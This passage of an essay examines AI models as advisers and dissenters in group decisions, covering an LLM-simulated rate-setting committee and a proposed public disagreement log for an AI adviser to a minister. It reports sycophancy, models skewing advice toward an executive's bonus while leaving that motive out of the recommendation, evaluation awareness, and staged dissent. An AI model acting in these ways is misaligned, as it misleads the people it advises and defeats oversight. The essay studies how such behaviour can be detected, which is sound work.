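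In two-thirds of the groups, a system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 followed the chat. After each new message, it scored three possible responses from 0 to 100: summarising the discussion, prompting a quiet member, or arguing for an alternative. If the highest score exceeded 70, it sent that response to the whole group or privately to one member. The score for arguing rose when members agreed quickly without considering other candidates.

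All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of 46 groups without the system (32.6%) and in 26 of 46 with it (56.5%), whether the messages were public or private. The odds of success were 2.69 times as high with the system (confidence interval 1.15 to 6.28). Since most groups received summaries as well as objections, the experiment cannot show how much the objections contributed.

Part of the gain may also come from how the researchers counted success. They counted a group as a failure if only two of its three members chose correctly, and groups with the system were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some groups may have needed help only to persuade the last member. But groups that received public messages also shared more of their private information about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 items compared with 1.7, so the system probably did improve their reasoning.

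The AI system did not know the candidates' ratings. It objected because members were agreeing too quickly. This resembles staged dissent, except that the objections came openly from a facilitator. Such objections can improve a decision by making people check it. But an outsider who later reads them should not think less of the decisions, because the AI would also have objected to a quick agreement on the right candidate.

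*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes an experiment with 2,611 people in which a bot added missing arguments to ten-minute discussions about AI in healthcare. People covered more arguments even when they knew that the bot was an AI, which suggests that an assigned objector does not have to pass for a human to broaden a discussion.

AI objections can also make it easier for a person to disagree. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior group member said of an AI devil's advocate, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examined this in 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". In one version, an AI posted its own counterarguments at regular intervals, and participants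 were more satisfied. In the other, the junior could also send objections privately to the AI, which reworded them and posted them as its own. Juniors in this version participated more but felt less safe speaking up and were less satisfied.

The researchers had expected juniors to feel safer if their dissent was disguised as the AI's. They warn that the disguise may instead lead groups to discount or overlook human dissent. It would also make the record misleading to outsiders, since a log of the AI's disagreements would include some of the junior's. Unsigned judicial dissents hide which judge disagreed, but readers at least know it was one of the judges.

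### Simulated rate-setting committees

Economists have built whole committees of language models and let them vote. In Kazinnik and Sinclair's *FOMC In Silico* (2026), twelve copies of GPT-4o play the voting members of the FOMC. Each copy, or agent, has a member's biography and past views, and it reads the economic data available at the time. A meeting then runs as follows:

1. Each agent recommends an interest rate and states how confident it is.
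2. The agents discuss the economy without naming a rate, with junior members speaking first.
3. Each agent names the rate it now prefers, and the chair proposes one.
4. Agents indicate whether they are uncomfortable with the proposal, and the chair may revise it.
5. They vote. If a majority dissents, the committee adopts the median of the rates they prefer.

During the discussion, less confident agents change their minds more. For an agent with confidence $c_i$, the model sets the spread of its belief about the right rate, in percentage points, at

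$$\sigma_i = 0.25 \times \frac{1 - c_i}{c_i}$$

An agent that is 80% confident has a spread of about 0.06 points, and one that is 50% confident has a spread of 0.25 points. If a colleague's argument has a spread of 0.25 points, the standard rule for combining such estimates moves the confident agent 6% of the way towards the colleague's rate and the unsure agent halfway.

Kazinnik and Sinclair ran the simulation on 218 real meetings between 2000 and June 2026. It correctly predicted a rise, a cut or no change in 91% of them, with an average error of 0.08 percentage points. GPT-4o could recall most of the real decisions from its training, but the simulation's errors were about as small for meetings after its training data ended. Forecasts that the researchers recorded before finishing the system wrongly predicted a cut in April 2026 and a rise in June, when the committee made no change at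 either meeting. Hou, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FedSight AI*, report 93.75% accuracy for a similar simulation of meetings in 2023 and 2024. A simulation can predict the committee's decision without predicting who will dissent.

The simulated members of a typical committee dissent in about 4–8% of votes, much like real members, but only because the researchers set the threshold for dissent to match the historical rate. This threshold plays the same role as $\alpha$ in the earlier model of the unanimity norm. Because the simulation assumes the realistic rate, that rate is no evidence of how readily language models disagree.

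Removing the discussion of the economy or the chair's opening remarks from the simulation raised dissent by about 40%, which would take a rate of 6% to a little over 8%. The committee's forecasts were no less accurate. Discussion thus made the agents agree more without improving their predictions of the interest rate, so in this simulation a unanimous vote after a long debate was not evidence that the debate had improved the decision.

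The number of dissents also depended on who the members were. In a scenario with high inflation and rising unemployment, replacing four of the twelve members with well-known doves left almost no dissent, while replacing them with hawks produced up to 4.2 dissents per meeting on average.

### A captured chair and a public campaign

Kazinnik and Sinclair also simulated a President who demanded a rate one percentage point below the current one. In one version, he secretly controlled the chair's proposal, and the researchers varied how much. When he moved it at least a quarter of the way towards his demand, eight to eleven of the other eleven members dissented and the proposal failed. Even with a fully controlled chair, the final rate was 3.80%, compared with 3.81% without any pressure.

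Much of this follows from the rules, though it looks like a committee defending its independence. Moving the proposal a quarter of the way lowers it by about 0.3 points, and the agents dissent when a proposal is far enough from the rate they prefer. They would presumably have rejected the same proposal from a chair who had made an honest mistake. Real members may be more reluctant to dissent, since Howes and colleagues found that even those who wanted a very different rate rarely did.

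*FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2025), which used an earlier version of the simulation, also found that political pressure increased dissent. The later paper reproduces a prompt from the project's earlier stages that described the pressure to the agents and told them to consider how it might influence their positions "while maintaining Fed independence". If the 2025 result came from that prompt, the researchers had partly instructed the agents to resist the pressure.

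In the other version of the 2026 experiment, the President made his demand public to all the agents. The announcement contained no economic information, yet it lowered the final rate by about 0.1 points, a tenth of the cut he wanted. When he demanded an increase of one point, the rate rose by about 0.1 points. The agents had changed their own preferences, so no voting rule could undo the effect.

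The number of dissents was the same whether the pressure was public or secret. An outsider who saw only the votes would have known that a huge majority of the committee rejected the President's proposal, but not that he had shifted what that majority wanted. All twelve agents were copies of one language model, so an influence on one was likely to affect the rest in the same way. Adding more copies would not have given better protection against an error they shared, just as adding witnesses does not help when a hidden fault in a line-up sways all of them.

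## Designing and testing a public disagreement record for an AI adviser

Suppose that a minister takes about a hundred important decisions a year and consults one AI adviser on each. Her ministry could keep a disagreement record to let outsiders judge whether the adviser is independent:

1. Officials give the adviser a brief with the proposal and the evidence, but not the minister's opinion.
2. The adviser logs whether it would approve the proposal, and why.
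3. The minister reads the advice and decides.
4. The ministry later publishes the log beside the decisions, including the agreements.

The scheme, including the numbers in its examples, is hypothetical except for the parts that come from named sources. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to proposing it. Under its proposal, AI companies would record each important decision before acting on it, along with who had challenged it and what the challenger said. The challengers are people, but several of the paper's rules would suit an AI adviser.

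The order of the steps matters. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a challenge logged after the decision proves only that somebody heard the dissent, not that it could have changed anything. Language models add a further danger. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) prove that if a chatbot picks examples to fit a user's theory, and the user mistakes them for independent evidence, even a perfectly rational user becomes more confident without getting closer to the truth. In their experiment, 557 people started from 2-4-6 and tried to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, which was that all three were even. Only 5.9% found it with an ordinary version of GPT-5.1 that was given each guess before it supplied the next example, compared with 29.5% when the examples came from a random list.

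Hiding the minister's opinion may not be enough, because a model can often infer what the person it works for wants. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) reports 5,757 trials in which eight models advised a fictional company on whether to cut its investment in research or marketing. A cut would raise short-term profit at the expense of later years, and the chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if profit reached a target. The trials varied whether the company was just above or just below the target, and also varied two sentences that told the model whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. Every model was instructed to be objective, and none was told what the chief executive wanted.

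When profit was just short of the target, models recommended cutting 8.1 percentage points more of the budget if they reported to the chief executive, 3.5 points more if they reported to the board, and 4.3 points more if they reported to the auditor. The difference between the chief executive and the other two combined was significant, but only in a one-sided test. The effect disappeared for a purchase that did not affect the bonus. Five of the eight models reacted strongly and three did not, but So and Imas chose them partly to include both kinds, and several were already old, so the average is a poor guide to current systems. A ministry could tell its AI adviser that it reports to parliament, but the auditor result suggests that this would not remove the bias entirely.

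### Does an AI adviser meet the conditions for credible dissent?

A human dissent gets much of its weight from the dissenter's circumstances, such as a secure job and a long record. An AI adviser has few of these by default, though a ministry could create substitutes for most of them.

A US federal judge has life tenure, so she keeps her job whatever she writes. An AI adviser has no such protection. Its developer can retrain it, and the ministry can replace it with a more agreeable one. Both may also be able to read every answer, which would put the adviser in the most exposed position under the judicial trilemma.

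The pressure to agree also starts before the adviser takes up its post, because the ratings used in training tend to reward agreement. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) argues formally that agreeing is then the rational strategy for a model that cannot represent honesty and agreement separately. A contract that fixed the model and its standing instructions for two years would stop anyone from punishing a dissent during that time, but it would not help if the model was already compliant when it arrived.

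A judge who dissents presumably thinks the matter worth the effort, but a language model can write a dissent in seconds, so its dissents may include trivial objections alongside serious ones. But in the whistleblowing model of appeal courts, unanimity was most informative when nothing deterred judges from dissenting, and an honest AI adviser's assent would be informative for the same reason. To separate serious objections from trivial ones, the ministry could limit the adviser to ten formal dissents a year or ask it how likely each decision is to prove sound.

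Lisa Cook's vote for a higher interest rate was informative partly because she had earlier voted for cuts. An AI adviser cannot build such a history if a new version replaces it every few months. Outsiders should treat each version as a new adviser unless the old and new versions give much the same answers to the same briefs.

They also need to know that nobody swapped the model between those dates. Anthropic's FlashProve, a research prototype, can prove this in principle. The provider first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and attaches a mathematical proof to each reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that checking a proof takes about 17 seconds. Generating the proofs takes at least 70 times as much computing per chip as running the model normally.

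FlashProve is not yet practical for a ministry. It handles only about 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 English words) and requires the model to answer without random variation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). The lack of variation would be useful here, because officials could not resubmit the same brief until they got an answer they liked. But a valid proof only identifies the model that answered and does not show whether its developer had trained it to please.

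If twenty ministries consult copies of one model, the copies share its errors, like the twelve agents in the simulated FOMC. The advantage is that all twenty ministries contribute to a single record, which grows twenty times as fast as one ministry's would.

An AI adviser can explain every answer at length, which few ministers' human advisers do, but the explanation may leave out what mattered. In one trial by So and Imas, a model calculated in its working that cutting research would earn the chief executive his bonus, then wrote that the bonus should not be the main reason. The recommendation it sent him called for the cut, citing the lead chemist's departure and omitting both the calculation and the remark about the bonus.

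The log should therefore include the adviser's reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers of AI agents log inputs, outputs and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. *TRACE* (2026) offers a standard format for these entries, with fields for the claim, the evidence, what was tested, what failed and what is still missing. But the logged reasoning is still only text the model produced, and So and Imas caution that it does not establish why the model recommended the cut.

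A public disagreement record needs someone who acts on the dissents. A dissent on a US court of appeals can lead to a rehearing by judges with the power to reverse the ruling, but nobody has to act on an AI adviser's dissent. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a record makes people answerable but not accountable, and that "the name is decoration" if the record can change nothing.

### Telling informed dissent from staged dissent

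Dissent carries almost no penalty for an AI system, so it is easy to fake. A developer who knew that outsiders distrust constant agreement could train a model to oppose a quarter of the minister's decisions at random.

Suppose that 70 of the minister's 100 decisions prove sound and 30 unsound. The independent adviser from the earlier example dissents from 7 sound decisions and 18 unsound ones. The staged dissenter also dissents 25 times, but it picks decisions at random, so on average it dissents from 17.5 sound decisions and 7.5 unsound ones.

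| Adviser | Dissents from sound decisions | Dissents from unsound decisions | Probability of sound, given assent | Probability of sound, given dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 7 | 18 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Staged dissenter | 17.5 | 7.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Compliant | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | – |

A count of dissents cannot distinguish the first two advisers. The likelihood ratio of an assent can, because it compares how often the adviser agrees with sound decisions and with unsound ones:

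$$LR = \frac{P(\text{assent} \mid \text{sound})}{P(\text{assent} \mid \text{unsound})}$$

The likelihood ratio of assent is 0.90/0.40, or 2.25, for the independent adviser and 0.75/0.75, or 1, for the staged dissenter. The staged dissenter's assent is therefore as uninformative as that of an adviser who always agrees.

Most real AI advisers probably fall between always agreeing with the minister and judging independently. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested AI advice on 1,500 people in 30 kinds of decision. The AI flattered its users and favoured considerations that supported their initial leanings, yet on average its advice moved people away from those leanings. A somewhat sycophantic adviser can therefore still be informative. An adviser that followed the minister half the time and judged independently otherwise would agree with 95% of sound decisions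 and 70% of unsound ones, a ratio of 1.36.

The test becomes sharper if the adviser also states a probability $p$ that each decision will prove sound. Outsiders can then score it by the average of

$$(p - o)^2$$

where $o$ is 1 if the decision proved sound and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An independent adviser who says 0.84 when it agrees and 0.28 when it dissents scores 0.15. A staged dissenter who uses the same two figures scores 0.27, which is worse than the 0.21 it would get by saying 0.70 every time. Random dissent therefore becomes costly to the adviser's reputation even though it costs nothing to write.

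### What can go wrong with the test

With 100 decisions and agreed outcomes, the test is decisive, because a random dissenter would oppose 18 or more of the 30 unsound decisions only about once in two million attempts. With 20 decisions, 14 sound and 6 unsound, the test is much weaker. An independent adviser's record would rule out random dissent at the usual 5% level only about 56% of the time. A new model version used for a few months might never advise on enough decisions to rule it out.

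People will also disagree about which decisions were sound. It may take decades to learn whether a new railway was worth building, and a minister's opponents may never agree that it was. The next table shows how this and other problems would distort the likelihood ratio that outsiders calculate.

| Problem | Independent adviser | Staged dissenter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| Reviewers misjudge a fifth of outcomes at random | 1.46 | 1.00 |
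| Reviewers class 30% of sound decisions that drew a dissent as unsound | 2.48 | 1.27 |
| The minister drops half of the unsound proposals that the adviser opposes | 1.58 | 0.88 |
| Officials try up to three wordings of each brief until the adviser agrees | 1.27 | 1.00 |

Reviewers who know that the adviser objected to a decision may look for faults in it, and so make a random objection appear justified. Mistakes that depend on the dissent in this way make a useless adviser look better, whereas random mistakes make a good one look worse. Reviewers should therefore judge each decision before they see the log of dissents.

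An adviser will also look worse if the minister listens to it. If she dropped all 18 of the unsound proposals that the adviser opposed, the published log would contain only seven dissents, all from sound decisions. To prevent this, the minister could log her provisional view before reading the advice, so that the record would include the proposals she dropped. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly argue that the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge. Reviewers would still have to judge the dropped proposals on the evidence, because nobody would see how they turned out.

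Rewording the brief is harder to prevent. A minister's staff cannot rehearse a judge, but they can test briefs on a private copy of the adviser and submit only a version it approves. If the adviser judged each wording independently, as the table assumes, five attempts would reduce the ratio to 1.08, and assent would be almost worthless. Real rewordings would probably get more similar answers, so the ratio would fall less. As a check, an outside body could write its own briefs for some decisions and see whether the adviser still agrees.

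Publishing only the dissents would also defeat the test. An outsider would learn that 18 of the 25 decisions the adviser opposed were unsound, but random dissents would give the same result if 72% of all the minister's decisions were unsound. The outsider needs the agreements as well to tell whether the adviser did better than chance. A ministry could mislead outsiders even more by waiting for the outcomes and releasing only the seven or eight dissents that happened to be justified.

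### Asking the same adviser again

Outsiders can test an AI adviser without waiting for outcomes by rerunning an old brief and changing one thing at a time. This is easy because the adviser can consider the brief again without remembering it, whereas a judge would remember an old case.

| Change to the brief | Independent adviser | Compliant adviser | Staged dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs in a different order | Same answer | Same answer | Answer may change |
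| Minister's stated view reversed | Same answer, or a small shift | Answer follows the minister | Answer changes with the minister, except when it dissents |
| Key evidence reversed | Answer follows the evidence | Same answer | Answer unrelated to the evidence |

The simplest measure of compliance is how much the adviser's approval depends on the minister's stated view:

$$\Delta = P(\text{approve} \mid \text{minister in favour}) - P(\text{approve} \mid \text{minister against})$$

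This figure should be close to 0 for an independent adviser and 1 for a compliant one. But a small positive figure is not necessarily a fault, because a minister may know things that the brief leaves out. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and Sicilia, 2025) separates a reasonable response to a user's opinion from the extra shift that occurs because the opinion is the user's. The ministry's critics could do the same by attributing the opinion to an equally informed stranger in some reruns and counting only the additional effect of the minister's name as deference.

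The loyalty experiment suggests two more controls. Reruns should include decisions in which the minister has no personal stake, like the purchase that did not affect the bonus. They can also vary who benefits. In a follow-up with four models that all reported to the chief executive, So and Imas found that a bonus at stake raised the recommended cut by 12.2 points when it was the chief executive's, but by 4.2 points when it was another executive's.

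Unlike outcomes, reruns can be distorted if the model recognises a test and behaves better than it did in real use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this "evaluation awareness" among the limits of outside testing. Mixing reruns with live requests in the same format would make them harder to spot, though the model may still recognise a rerun if the brief concerns a law that passed two years ago. Outsiders also need the original model, so the contract would have to require the developer to keep retired versions available.

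### How much to publish, and when

A full log makes the test as strong as possible but reveals the most about confidential decisions. Publishing a random sample of 20 entries would protect more secrets, but the test would be weak, as described above. A better compromise is to publish every vote and outcome but the full text of only some entries.

A sample is much better at catching omissions. Suppose the ministry left ten of its 100 decisions out of the log. An auditor who picked 20 decisions at random from the ministry's other files and checked the log for each would find at least one missing about 90% of the time.

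How long the ministry should wait before publishing a dissent depends on whom the delay should protect. If it published each dissent the same day, as the Bank of England nearly does, the minister's opponents would quote it in the next debate, giving her a reason to want a more agreeable adviser. If it waited five years, as the Federal Reserve does with its transcripts, reviewers could judge more of the outcomes, but the minister might have left office and the model might have been replaced. A two-year delay might suit many decisions.

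The ministry could still prove at once that an entry exists by publishing a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the text that will no longer match if anybody edits it. This would be one way to make the log tamper-evident, as the *Singapore Consensus* recommends. Where secrecy is unavoidable, Rosenbacke and colleagues would let a company withhold the content for a stated reason and period, but would require it to disclose that the record exists. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) suggests another compromise, anonymising transcripts and giving only independent evaluators access to them.

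Secrecy also weakens the test if the minister chooses what to withhold. Withholding only the 18 justified dissents would have the same effect as dropping the proposals, and would make the adviser seem wrong whenever it objected. But publicity can discourage candour. Newcomers at the Federal Reserve asked fewer questions once they expected the public to read what they said. Being quoted may not affect a model's advice, but its developer might object and could train the next version to give blander advice.

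### Who should keep the log

An outside custodian would stop the ministry from quietly deleting entries. The embedded evaluators that AI companies promised in September 2026 give some idea of what an outsider can achieve. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators the same access that employees have, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it.

By mid-October, six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had office space at Anthropic and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can dispute a redaction in public. Other evaluators have less freedom, and those in the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

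OpenAI announced its first four assessors in November. Some researchers thought the assessors' access fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

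An earlier METR project, which Anthropic says is separate from its September promise, shows that outsiders may be able to check little even when an evaluator sees a great deal. Anthropic let METR publish the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. A ministry would often have similarly good reasons for secrecy, and outsiders would find it just as hard to tell whether a given reason was good or merely convenient.

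These evaluators assess AI companies, not the advice governments receive. METR's access at Anthropic excludes customer data, which would presumably include a ministry's exchanges with Claude. The ministry would therefore need its own custodian, such as a national audit office, to receive each entry automatically as the adviser wrote it.

The custodian's terms could borrow from those agreed between OpenAI and Apollo Research, one of the four assessors (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how each redaction affects its conclusions. Without these explanations, readers could not tell a clean record from a heavily edited one.

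The custodian of the minister's log should not depend on the ministry or the developer for its income, which is another reason to prefer an audit office that answers to parliament. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the company's requirements and rules out evaluators who hold equity in the company they assess. Yet Anthropic pays directly for an evaluation by Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports.

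### Making dissent trigger a review

The ministry could promise that whenever the minister overrules the adviser, a senior official outside her office will review the decision before it takes effect. Twenty-five reviews would cover 18 of the 30 unsound decisions with the independent adviser, but only seven or eight with the staged dissenter, no more than a random selection would. The rule is therefore useful only if the dissents are informed, but as the reviewers' verdicts accumulate, they also help the ministry find out whether that is so.

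For that purpose, reviewers also need to examine some decisions that the adviser supported. Otherwise nobody would look for the 12 unsound decisions it missed, and outsiders could not calculate the likelihood ratio. If reviewers checked a random ten of the 75 agreed decisions each year, they would find only one or two unsound ones, so it would take several years to estimate the adviser's rate of mistaken agreement.

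Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that reviewers judge the decision rather than its outcome. A serious bad outcome or signs of a faulty process would trigger a review. Reviewers would then check whether the people responsible disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered the warning in writing and left the critic alone. This would protect a minister who overruled the adviser for good reasons and was unlucky. It would also avoid much of the argument over which decisions proved sound. However, the likelihood ratio would then measure something slightly different, because a reasonable decision is not necessarily one that proves sound.

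Reviews would also give the ministry a motive to buy an adviser that dissents less, because each dissent would mean more work. The appeal courts avoid this problem because panels cannot choose their own members. A ministry could come closer to this if the custodian chose the model.

### Objections to the record

Critics could object that the record tests the adviser's independence from the minister, when its independence from its developer matters more. An adviser might constantly disagree with the minister and still favour its developer, for example when she is deciding how to regulate AI companies or which of them should get a contract. Two copies of the model would share the bias, and so would its retired versions. Testers could partly check for it by rerunning the brief with a competitor's name in place of the developer's and seeing whether the advice changes, but that would not reveal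 a bias in favour of the whole industry. The ministry would do better to rely on human advisers for decisions that affect AI developers.

Another worry is that a public log would give the adviser a veto. A minister who expects to see "overruled her AI adviser" in the newspapers may give way even when she is right. If the adviser is independent, giving way every time would prevent 18 unsound decisions and block 7 sound ones, which may be a good exchange. If it is a staged dissenter, giving way every time would prevent 7 or 8 unsound decisions and block about 17 sound ones. At first, the minister knows no more than outsiders about which kind she has. A delay before publication would reduce the pressure, and publishing her written reasons beside each dissent would let a minister who was right take the credit. However, she would still be the one who answers to voters, and a long list of dissents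 could weaken her authority even if most of the objections were wrong.

Selective compliance may be the hardest problem to solve. Suppose the adviser judges 90 routine decisions independently but always agrees on the ten that the minister cares about most. If seven of those ten are sound, the likelihood ratio of its assent over all 100 decisions is still 1.98, close to the 2.25 of an adviser that judges every decision independently. On the ten decisions themselves the ratio is 1, so assent is no evidence that a decision is sound, but the good overall record could make it seem credible.

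The only remedy is to examine the important decisions separately. An independent adviser would agree with all ten of them only about 3% of the time, so even this small group could raise strong suspicion. But outsiders would have to choose the ten before seeing how the adviser voted, because anyone who searches enough groups of decisions will eventually find one in which it always agreed.
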